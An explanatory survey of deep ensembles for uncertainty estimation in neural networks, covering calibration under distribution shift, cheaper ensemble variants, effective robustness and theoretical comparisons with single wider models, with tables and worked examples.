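Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, proposed the following method:

1. Choose one network design whose output is a probability for each category.
2. Make several copies, five by default, and give each its own random starting weights.
3. Train every copy separately on the whole training set, in its own random order, to minimise a strictly proper scoring rule such as negative log-likelihood.
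4. For a new input, average the copies' probabilities.

Adversarial training, which is optional, adds copies of the training examples, slightly altered to increase the network's loss. It helped on some data sets but made less difference as the ensemble grew. Bagging made the results worse because each network then saw fewer distinct examples. Random starting weights and a random order of training examples were enough to make the members differ.

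Averaging makes an ensemble less confident when its members disagree. If three members give "cat" 95% and two give "dog" 95% and "cat" 5%, the average for "cat" is 59%. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, because each member contributes at most its own highest probability. Lower confidence helps if the members are overconfident, but if they are already well calibrated, averaging can make the ensemble underconfident.

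For a numerical prediction, each network outputs a mean and a variance. The ensemble's mean is the average of the members' means, and its variance is the average of their variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose the three models that predicted 8, 10 and 15 degrees each give a variance of 4. The ensemble predicts 11 degrees with a variance of 4 + 8.67 = 12.67.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, larger ensembles made fewer errors and had better probabilities.

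| Members | Error rate | Error rate, five guesses allowed | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 6.1% | 0.959 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 5.3% | 0.867 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 4.6% | 0.809 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 4.4% | 0.789 |

The values in the last column fall as members are added, much like the variance of an average whose members have correlated errors. The curve 0.770 + 0.189/M passes through the values for one and ten members and gives 0.808 for five, almost exactly the measured value. If the pattern continued, adding more members would never bring the value below 0.770.

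Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested ensembles of five small networks on ten numerical prediction tasks. They compared the results with published ones for Monte Carlo dropout, a method that needs less computation and obtains varied predictions from one network. The ensembles had a lower negative log-likelihood on eight tasks, but also a larger typical error on eight. On the energy data, the ensembles' predictions were less accurate, with a root mean squared error of 2.09 compared with 1.66 for dropout, but their uncertainty estimates were better, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.38 compared with 1.99. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error.

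In the same study, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested inputs from categories missing from the training set. Networks trained on handwritten digits had to classify letters, so every possible answer was wrong. Adding members made the ensemble's predictions on letters less certain, whereas dropout still produced highly confident predictions for some letters. The members' predictions agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Different random starts did not help there, because the resemblance pushed all the members toward the same wrong answer.

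### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Members' probabilities make it possible to distinguish uncertainty due to noise from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. The usual measure is entropy, −Σ p·ln p, summed over the categories. It is zero when one category has all the probability and highest when all are equally likely. The split is:

- total uncertainty: the entropy of the members' average prediction
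- aleatoric part: the average of the members' own entropies
- epistemic part: the first minus the second

The table applies this to two members and two categories.

| Members' probabilities | Average | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 and 10/90 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 50/50 and 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 90/10 and 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

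The first two ensembles make the same prediction for different reasons. In the first, each member gives its answer a fairly high probability, but the answers conflict. The training data therefore support two incompatible rules, and an engineer might collect more examples, which could show which rule is right. In the second, both members give each outcome a probability of about one half. More data of the same kind would probably not help, so an engineer might add a sensor instead.

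The epistemic part measures disagreement among the members. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the members' predictions from their mean prediction. In the first row, each member's divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368. For numerical predictions, the variance splits the same way. In the temperature example, the aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part is 8.67.

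The third row has no epistemic part even if both members are wrong. Researchers still dispute what disagreement between members measures. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, stress that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. If a model of taxi fares uses only the distance, variation caused by traffic counts as aleatoric. If the model also uses the time of day, it can predict some of that variation.

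### Why different starts lead to different answers

The success of deep ensembles puzzled researchers working on Bayesian neural networks. In principle, a Bayesian network averages the predictions of all possible weights, giving more influence to those that better explain the data. That calculation is infeasible for large networks, so researchers approximate it, often with a simple distribution around one trained solution. These approximations had a more developed theory than deep ensembles but usually performed worse.

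Fort and colleagues tested an explanation based on the loss landscape, in which each position is one setting of all the network's weights and the height is the training loss. Training moves downhill from a random starting point. A large network's landscape has many valleys, and networks in different valleys may fit the training data equally well but give different answers on other inputs. According to this explanation, training runs from different starting points reach different valleys, while the usual Bayesian approximations explore only one.

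They trained three networks of different sizes on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. They then compared networks trained from separate starts with variations of a single network, made by saving it at different points in training, switching units off, or adding random changes to its weights. The variations gave similar answers even when their weights were quite far apart. Networks from separate starts had almost unrelated weights and disagreed much more often.

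The difference was also large on images outside the ten categories. The table shows disagreement on photographs of house numbers, using a measure proportional to the epistemic part above.

| How the five members were made | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Separate random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions from one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Bell-shaped distribution with five main directions | 0.087 |
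| Bell-shaped distribution, each weight varied separately | 0.034 |

The random starting weights made networks differ more than the random order of the training examples did. The advantage of separate starts over variations around one solution grew as the task became harder, the network more powerful, and the images more distorted. Fort and colleagues offer the result for distorted images as an explanation for the ensembles' good results under shift.

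Training the networks from different starting points did not make their errors independent. If two networks each classify 90% of images correctly into ten categories and their errors are unrelated, they would disagree on 18.9% of the images. The networks in the experiment disagreed less often than this kind of calculation predicts. They made some of the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did despite working separately.

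### Seven methods on shifted data

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift. They tested seven:

- an unmodified network
- the same network with temperature scaling
- Monte Carlo dropout
- a deep ensemble of ten networks
- stochastic variational inference (SVI), a Bayesian approximation that gives every weight its own distribution
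- dropout in the last layer only
- SVI in the last layer only

The tests covered images, text, advertising records and DNA.

| Training data | Shifted test data | Inputs from outside the training categories |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Rotated or displaced digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 16 kinds of damage at 5 levels of severity | House numbers |
| ImageNet photographs | The same 80 combinations | None |
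| Messages from 10 newsgroups | Messages from 10 other newsgroups | Sentences from another collection |
| 37 million advertising records | Category values replaced at random | None |
| DNA of 10 classes of bacteria | None | DNA of 60 other classes |

On both photograph collections, accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as image damage, such as blur, became more severe. The methods had similarly small calibration errors at low severity, but the ensemble was the best calibrated at higher severity. It was also the most accurate under shift.

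The next table summarises the expected calibration error across the damaged versions of each photograph collection. A quarter of the versions had errors below the lower quartile, and a quarter had errors above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
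| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| SVI | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| SVI, last layer | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Dropout was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble at the lower quartiles, but the ensemble was clearly better calibrated at the upper ones. The ensemble also had the best median Brier scores. It scored 0.299 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.425 for the unmodified network, and 0.667 on ImageNet, compared with 0.733.

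Temperature scaling did well while the data stayed close to the original but lost much of its benefit as the shift grew. It still improved on the unmodified network for photographs, but on the advertising records it raised the median calibration error from 0.097 to 0.113. On the digits, nearly every other method except the unmodified network had better Brier scores than temperature scaling under shift.

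To test whether ensembles help only because they have more parameters, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the unmodified and dropout networks. Under medium to strong shift, these wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated than the originals. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did a little better than smaller ones, but five networks gave most of the improvement.

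The ensemble did not lead on every test. On digits, SVI was the least accurate method without a shift, but it had the best Brier score under strong shift and was less often confidently wrong. SVI was hard to train on larger problems, though, and failed on the advertising records. On those records, the ensemble had the best Brier score until about 60% of the category values were random, and then dropout overtook it. The ensemble's median calibration error on the same records was 0.100, no better than the unmodified network's.

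The bacteria test shows that a good ranking does not guarantee accurate confidence. On a mixture of known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right on fewer than 65% of the predictions it made with at least 90% confidence. This figure depends on the mixture, because every prediction for an unknown class is wrong, but a user who relied on the stated confidence would have been badly misled.

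In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this protocol on CIFAR-10 with a different network and measured how far performance fell between undamaged images and those damaged at the highest severity.

| Method | Accuracy, undamaged | Accuracy, severity 5 | Calibration error, undamaged | Calibration error, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 55.8% | 0.034 | 0.323 |
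| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.6% | 57.8% | 0.021 | 0.251 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% | 0.007 | 0.206 |

The ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated on undamaged images, but at severity 5 its confidence was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Its accuracy at that severity was only 1.7 points higher than the single network's and no higher than dropout's. Most of the benefit was in better probabilities, with a negative log-likelihood of 1.68 for the ensemble and 2.55 for the single network. Disagreement among the ensemble's members gave some warning, rising from 0.037 on undamaged images to 0.176 at severity 5 and 0.277 on house numbers.

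These results made deep ensembles the standard comparison for new uncertainty methods. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still described them as the de facto gold standard, but noted that their lead narrows when researchers calibrate the individual networks first. The lead also depends on the task. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, no method ranked consistently above the others under the most severe shifts, and the ensembles' uncertainty ranges were too narrow overall.

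### Cheaper substitutes

Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. Most methods that need less computation or storage share something between the ensemble's members, which tends to make the members more alike.

Monte Carlo dropout makes all its predictions with one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units during training so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during prediction, running each input through the network several times and averaging the answers. It needs less training and storage than a deep ensemble, but not less prediction time. For each photograph, Ovadia and colleagues used 128 passes through one network for dropout and one pass through each of ten networks for the ensemble. The dropout passes are all variations around one solution,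 and in the 2026 CIFAR-10 test they disagreed half as much at severity 5 as the members of the deep ensemble did (0.088 compared with 0.176).

In BatchEnsemble, all members share one table of weights for each layer. Each member multiplies every shared weight by two numbers of its own, one for the weight's row and one for its column. For four members and a layer with 512 rows and 512 columns, separate networks need 4 × 512 × 512 = 1,048,576 weights. BatchEnsemble needs 512 × 512 + 4 × (512 + 512) = 266,240, which is 1.6% more than a single network.

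BatchEnsemble's patterns may be too restrictive to produce members that differ. In Zamyatin and colleagues' test, its accuracy at severity 5 was 54.7% and its calibration error was 0.308, both close to the single network's. Its members' disagreement was 0.008, less than a twentieth of the deep ensemble's. On handwritten digits, the members had nearly identical weights and almost never disagreed, so a warning system based on their disagreement would hardly ever be triggered.

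Zamyatin and colleagues used smaller networks and shorter training than BatchEnsemble's inventors, which may partly explain why the inventors got better results. BatchEnsemble has also done better on tabular data. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026), it had the best uncertainty scores under shift on the Adult data set and tied for first with the deep ensemble on another.

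Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), in *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, divide one network into several smaller ones that share no weights. With M members, each layer of a member starts at 1/M of the original width, and the designer multiplies this by a factor α. The total number of weights in such a layer is α²/(M·γ) times that of a single network, where γ is the number of further groups within each member. With four members and α = γ = 2, the layers have half as many weights as a single network's. (The saving for a whole network is smaller, because not every part shrinks equally.)

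The next table compares these methods on undamaged CIFAR-10 photographs, with four members in each ensemble. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are standard image networks with 18 and 50 layers.

| Network | Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Weights, millions | Operations per image, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Single network | 94.0% | 0.238 | 11.2 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-18 | BatchEnsemble | 92.9% | 0.257 | 11.2 | 2.22 |
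| ResNet-18 | Packed-Ensembles | 94.3% | 0.178 | 8.2 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-18 | Deep ensemble | 95.1% | 0.156 | 44.7 | 2.22 |
| ResNet-50 | Single network | 95.1% | 0.211 | 23.5 | 1.30 |
| ResNet-50 | BatchEnsemble | 93.9% | 0.255 | 23.6 | 5.19 |
| ResNet-50 | Packed-Ensembles | 95.9% | 0.137 | 14.6 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Deep ensemble | 96.0% | 0.136 | 94.1 | 5.19 |

BatchEnsemble saves storage but needs as many operations as the deep ensemble. With the larger network, Packed-Ensembles almost matches the deep ensemble with less than a sixth of the weights and a fifth of the operations. With the smaller network, it improves accuracy by only 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 for the deep ensemble, but it achieves most of the deep ensemble's gain in negative log-likelihood. Laurent and colleagues also found that the method does better relative to deep ensembles when the original network is large. A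 large network probably has more capacity to spare, so its smaller parts can still learn the task.

Many developers no longer train networks from random weights. They use fine-tuning, which means taking a large network already trained on a broad collection of data and adjusting it for their own task. *Asymmetric Duos* (Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss, 2025) points out that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to end up in the same valley of the loss surface. An ensemble of them therefore gains less than one trained from scratch, although it still multiplies the computation needed to run the model.

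A Duo pairs a large network with a much smaller one of a different design. One possible pair is ConvNeXt-Base, which classifies 84.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly and uses 15 billion operations per photograph, and a smaller network that classifies 79.7% correctly and uses 1.6 billion. Running both takes about 11% more computation than running the large network alone, whereas adding a second copy of the large network would double the computation. The Duo's output is a weighted sum of the two networks' scores, with the weights chosen using held-out data.

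The extra 10% to 20% of computation improved results by up to 10% to 15%. Zhou and colleagues plot these gains as a share of the distance to a perfect score, so a 10% gain on an accuracy of 84% would be 1.6 percentage points. The smallest partner networks did not improve accuracy, and weighting the two networks equally could make the pair significantly worse than the large network alone.

All the networks in these tests had already been temperature-scaled, so the Duos did little to improve calibration. They helped more with separating right answers from wrong ones, even when Zhou and colleagues kept the large network's answer and used the pair only to measure confidence. The small network's weight can also fall to zero if it does not help on the held-out data. As with stacking, this safeguard protects the user only as long as new inputs resemble those data.

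## Whether one larger model does as well, 2020 to 2025

A developer could use the computation needed to train an ensemble of five networks to train a single larger one instead. Ovadia and colleagues found that doubling a network's width did not help when the test data differed from the training data, which suggested that ensembles offer a benefit under such shifts that size alone does not. Later studies compared ensembles with single networks of any size that performed equally well on data like the training data. On most of the shifts tested, the ensembles' advantage disappeared.

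### Effective robustness

A model can do better on shifted data simply because it does better on all data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of two models. Model A is right on 80% of the standard test set and 75% of the shifted one, and model B on 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points to the shift and A only 5. To separate robustness from general accuracy, they define

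effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on the standard test set)

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. Researchers find β by plotting the two accuracies of many ordinary models and fitting a line, after rescaling both axes to stretch the regions near 0% and 100%. Suppose the line gives 68% for models with a standard accuracy of 80%, and 80% for those at 90%. Model A then has an effective robustness of +7 points and model B of −4.

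High effective robustness alone does not make a model useful. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test of small changes between video frames. But ResNet-50 networks trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ordinary ResNet-50 networks.

The definition works only if ordinary models lie close to a line. Taori and colleagues found that 78 ordinary ImageNet networks did. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) extended the test to more than 3,000 models, including random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line explains.

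| Training data | Shifted test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs of the same ten categories (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | The original photographs with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
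| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks already trained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10, changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why such lines exist. It has two equally common categories, and the inputs of each form a round, bell-shaped cloud in a space with many dimensions. A linear classifier, which decides by the sign of a weighted sum, has accuracy Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative bell curve and z measures how far the classifier separates the centres of the clouds relative to the clouds' width. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α and the width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. With many dimensions, that direction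 is almost perpendicular to the one the classifier uses, so the move barely affects accuracy, and the shifted accuracy is close to Φ(αz/γ). With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, classifiers that are 90%, 95% and 99% accurate fall to about 81.5%, 87.5% and 94.8%.

In this model, an ensemble that averages the scores of several linear classifiers is itself a linear classifier. It may have a higher z than its members, but it lies on the same line.

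### Ensembles on the line

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, tested whether deep ensembles have effective robustness. They trained ten network designs for CIFAR-10 and three for ImageNet five times each, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. They then formed five ensembles of four from each set of five networks. They based the comparison line on 137 single CIFAR-10 networks trained by Miller and colleagues and the 78 ordinary ImageNet networks.

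The ensembles lay on the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under distribution shift. Abe and colleagues also fitted separate lines to ensembles and single networks, and the coefficients differed by at most 1%. An ensemble was more accurate than its members under shift, but by about as much as its higher in-distribution accuracy predicted.

Ensembles had shown their largest advantages in the quality of their probabilities, so Abe and colleagues repeated the comparison with negative log-likelihood and the Brier score. In-distribution scores predicted scores under shift less closely than they had for accuracy, but ensembles and single networks with similar in-distribution scores still had similar scores under shift. Calibration is harder to compare, because a single network's expected calibration error in-distribution is a poor predictor of its calibration error under shift.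 A related measure, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, was predictable from in-distribution results, and it showed no advantage for ensembles either.

Combining networks of different designs did not help. Abe and colleagues grouped the single networks by accuracy and drew four at random from each group, so that the members differed in design but were about equally accurate. These ensembles had no effective robustness, and neither did Monte Carlo dropout or BatchEnsemble.

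These results are consistent with the earlier finding that ensembles do better under shift than their members. They imply that a single network with the same in-distribution performance as an ensemble should do as well under shift.

### Disagreement and the members' own uncertainty

Ensemble members disagree more on shifted data, and the usual explanation is that the training data constrain them less there. Abe and colleagues tested this by measuring uncertainty as 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. Like entropy, this measure splits exactly into the disagreement between members and the average uncertainty of each member. If two members give two classes probabilities of 90/10 and 10/90, the total uncertainty is 0.50, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' average uncertainty.

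At any given level of member uncertainty, the average disagreement between members was almost the same on familiar and shifted photographs. The differences were no more than a few percentage points, or not statistically significant. If the usual explanation were right, members with the same individual uncertainty, such as 0.18, should disagree more on the shifted photographs.

Average disagreement can still rise when the data shift. Suppose members disagree by 0.02 on easy photographs and by 0.15 on difficult ones, wherever the photographs come from. If 10% of in-distribution photographs are difficult, the average disagreement is 0.033. If 40% of shifted photographs are difficult, it is 0.072. The average more than doubles only because each member is unsure more often. An engineer who already knows how unsure each member is would therefore learn little more about whether the data have shifted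 by measuring how much the members disagree.

An exact Bayesian calculation behaves differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty has an exact formula, to 25 points between 0 and 5 and tested it between −5 and 0. Its variance was much higher outside the training range, even where the noise was the same. They therefore advise caution in treating disagreement within an ensemble as epistemic uncertainty.

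All the shifted photographs in these tests belonged to the training categories, so disagreement may still help to detect inputs from new categories, such as the house numbers and letters in earlier tests.

### Four small networks and one wide one

Two models with the same average score can be good at different things. Abe and colleagues therefore made a photograph-by-photograph comparison of an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one WideResNet-18-4, a wider version of the same design. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on newly collected photographs of the same categories.

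On the original test set, the ensemble's improvement over a single ResNet-18 on each photograph had a correlation of 0.81 with the wide network's improvement. On the new test set, the correlation was 0.76. Part of this correlation is automatic, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18 score. However, it was as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles or two equally good single networks, so the ensemble and the wide network helped on much the same photographs.

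The Krogh and Vedelsby identity, applied to the probability of each category, implies that the members' disagreement on a photograph equals the improvement of the ensemble's Brier score over the members' average score. If a wider network improves on the same photographs, disagreement also indicates where a larger model would do better.

Matching an ensemble with one wider model does not necessarily save computation. Making an ordinary layer four times as wide gives it about 16 times as many weights, while an ensemble of four models has four times as many.

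### An infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, looked for a mathematical reason. They studied random-feature models, which resemble a neural network in which only the last layer learns. Such a model computes D random functions of the input, called features, and predicts a number by taking a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts only the weights. If D is larger than the number of training examples N, the model is overparameterized, which means it can fit every example exactly, usually in many ways. Training that starts with all weights at zero finds the exact fit with the smallest weights.

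Their main theorem states that an average of infinitely many such models, each with its own random features, makes the same prediction on every input as one model with infinitely many features. Each member's prediction equals that of the infinitely wide model plus a random term, and the theorem depends on this term averaging to zero. The theorem covers all inputs, including shifted ones.

The theorem assumes that all members have the same training data, that extreme feature values are rare and that the features always allow an exact fit. These conditions do not guarantee that an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide model make exactly the same predictions. Suppose there is one training example, at x = 1, with the label 1. Each feature is ωˣ, where ω is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and each member has two features. At x = 3, a member predicts 1 if both its ωs are 1, 4 if both are 2, and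 3.4 otherwise. The infinite ensemble therefore predicts 2.95, but the infinitely wide model predicts 3.4. With four features per member, the ensemble's prediction rises to 3.21, and with 100 it is about 3.39. The predictions are exactly equal for Gaussian features, and in this example they are nearly equal once the members are wide.

Dern and colleagues also compared finite models with the same total number of features. An ensemble of M members has 1/M of one member's variance. A single model with M times as many features as one member has roughly the same variance as the ensemble, because variance is approximately inversely proportional to the number of features. In experiments on Californian house prices, ensembles and single models of equal total size had similar errors, both for random-feature models and for small neural networks.

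Members with fewer features than training examples behave differently. They cannot fit all the data, and averaging them acts like a penalty on large weights, whose strength depends on the members' width. The average is then not equivalent to a wide model trained without such a penalty. Dern and colleagues place decision trees and other classical members in this group. (A fully grown tree also has no wider version, so a developer cannot replace a forest with one larger tree.)

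The theorem also changes what the members' spread means. If their average is the infinitely wide model, their variance is the expected squared difference between one member and that model, so it measures how much the prediction would change with more capacity. With Gaussian features, the variance is also proportional to the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, which is zero at the training examples and usually grows with distance from them. In general, though, the variance and this uncertainty differ.

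Even in the Gaussian case, the variance depends on the members' width. It is proportional to 1/(D − N − 1), where D is the number of features and N is the number of training examples. With 100 training examples, widening the members from 201 features to 1,101 reduces the variance to a tenth, but the training data are just as sparse and any error in the infinitely wide model's prediction remains.

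### A different route to the same accuracy

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Agree to Disagree*, argue that ensembling and enlarging a network work in "completely distinct ways". They trained 3,000 networks, 100 for each combination of two designs, five widths and three image collections. Networks of the same kind gave different probabilities for individual photographs, but over a whole test set their probabilities had nearly the same distribution. Wang and Wang call this distributional equivalence.

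They object to explaining ensembles by comparing them with the average member, because a developer wants to beat the best one. Treating every prediction as fully confident, they prove that an ensemble of distributionally equivalent members does at least as well as any of them. The two explanations are closer than their objection suggests, because if all members have the same overall score, beating the average member means beating every member.

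A small example shows the difference between adding members and enlarging them. Suppose that every member is right on 85% of photographs, that half of the members are right on another 10%, and that none is right on the last 5%. Each member is right 90% of the time. If p is the probability of the true category and the loss is (1 − p)², one member's average loss is 0.10. Wang and Wang's formula for M members is

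loss = loss of an infinite ensemble + average disagreement / M

which here gives 0.075 + 0.025/M. Four members reach 0.081, and no number of them gets below 0.075. The average probability of the true category stays at 0.9 throughout. A larger network raises that average, for instance by learning some of the photographs that every small network gets wrong.

A developer can train two networks and use the formula to estimate how well an unlimited number would do. Two of these members, for example, are both right on 87.5% of photographs and both wrong on 7.5% (1 − 2 × 0.9 + 0.875 = 0.075). In Wang and Wang's tests, such estimates closely followed the actual scores of ensembles with up to 100 members.

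Their results do not overturn those of Abe and colleagues. They used ordinary test sets rather than shifted ones, and they too observed that ensembles and larger networks bring similar improvements. They acknowledge that they cannot yet explain the distributional equivalence they observed.

### What the spread estimates

Dern and colleagues conclude that the spread of an ensemble is not, in general, a standard measure of uncertainty. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, defend the spread as an estimate of how much the prediction could have turned out differently. They start with a bootstrap method, which trains networks on many reweighted versions of the data, and prove that with enough data this method gives the Bayesian value of epistemic uncertainty. The bootstrap estimate has one part due to the choice of training examples and another due to random starts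 and other randomness in training, and a deep ensemble varies only the latter.

Jain and Bates compared the parts on CIFAR-10 by training ten networks on each of ten reweighted versions of the data and another ten on the original. They used a similar procedure for three other datasets.

| Data | Effect of reweighting, relative to training randomness | Deep ensemble's estimate, relative to training randomness | Rank correlation of the ensemble's estimate with training randomness |
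|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

On these figures, a deep ensemble captures about 78% of the full estimate on CIFAR-10 (0.94/1.21) and 54% on skin lesions (0.83/1.55). It ranks inputs in nearly the same order as the full training-randomness component does. That is enough for many uses, such as choosing which cases to send to a human expert.

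The proof assumes that the network can represent the true rule and that new data follow that rule. It therefore does not cover the case where all the networks learn the same wrong rule. None of the four experiments includes a deliberate shift in the data.

The disagreement with Dern and colleagues is partly about what to call uncertainty. In both accounts, the spread comes from randomness in building the model. Jain and Bates suggest that developers may reduce uncertainty more by training a larger ensemble than by collecting more data. That is useful advice about computation, but it fits poorly with the usual view that epistemic uncertainty signals a need for more data.

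### Why bagging and forced diversity can do harm

Bagging made deep ensembles worse in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' tests, because each network trained on only some of the examples and random starts already made the networks differ. Suppose a deep ensemble's members have an average Brier score of 0.12 and a disagreement of 0.03. The ensemble scores 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09. If bagging raises the disagreement to 0.04 but worsens the members' average to 0.14, the ensemble gets a worse score of 0.14 − 0.04 = 0.10.

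The missing examples are only part of the explanation. In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found that bootstrapping had no benefit over simpler methods. Jain and Bates kept every example by giving each a random weight.

Other methods change the training objective to reward members for disagreeing. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023), a follow-up to the 2022 study by several of the same researchers, tested trade-offs between accuracy and diversity on nearly 600 ensembles. Giving up some of the members' accuracy for diversity could improve ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Discouraging diversity often did no harm to the large ones. In a comparison of over 1,000 ensembles, using larger members helped far more than combining different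 designs or training methods, even though larger members often disagreed less.

Part of the explanation is that whenever two members choose different categories, at least one is wrong. Two members that each err on 30% of inputs can disagree on up to 60%, but if each errs on 1%, they can disagree on at most 2%. To disagree more, at least one would have to be less accurate. This limit applies to their answers on in-distribution data, so members with different inputs or features can still agree there and differ when the data shifts.

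### Choosing between them

Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network. A developer with one good network can train three more with the same settings, in parallel on separate machines. A larger network may need a new design and new settings, and training one to match an ensemble is not always easy. On the shifts Abe and colleagues tested, the choice therefore depends mainly on cost and convenience.

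That conclusion may not carry over to shifts under which single models' accuracies do not follow a line. When Miller and colleagues tested networks on tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, those with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Network designs still differed widely even when each design's accuracy was averaged over ten training runs. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 photographs also gave a poor linear fit, with an R² of 0.44.

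A developer who knows only the in-distribution scores cannot tell which network will do well at the new hospital. If three of them would score 95%, 70% and 50% there, picking one at random would give 71.7% on average. A majority vote would be right 82.5% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% if each network also made all the mistakes of the better ones. Abe and colleagues did not test ensembles on these images, so whether a vote helps there would still have to be measured.

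Networks rose above the line mainly through more varied training data. On new photographs, Taori and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories and 1.5 for several trained on a billion Instagram images. A large quantity of data was not enough by itself. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images, one gained 1.1 points and the other lost 0.2. In Miller and colleagues' theory, extra data help if they contain information about the direction of the shift. Averaging networks does not add this information if none of them has it.

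## Shifts that mislead every member, 2020 to 2026

On the photograph benchmarks in the previous section, ensembles did about as well under shift as single networks with the same in-distribution scores. These average scores can hide inputs on which every member gives the same wrong answer. Members fail together if they have all learned the same misleading cue, or if they compute almost the same function. A system can also cause this failure when its decisions change the data it receives.

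### A cue that every member learns

Suppose networks must tell cows from camels, and in the training photographs 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A network that uses only the background is right 95% of the time. Shape is harder to learn, so a network that uses the animal's shape is right only 90% of the time. Suppose also that the shape networks make mistakes independently of one another and of the background.

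| | Three background networks | Three shape networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one member, familiar photographs | 95% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the vote, familiar photographs | 95% | 97.2% |
| Accuracy of the vote, random backgrounds | 50% | 97.2% |
| Photographs on which all three agree | 100% | 73% |

During training, each network learns to rely on the background because that cue makes it more accurate individually. When the backgrounds are random, the ensemble is wrong half the time, but its members still all agree.

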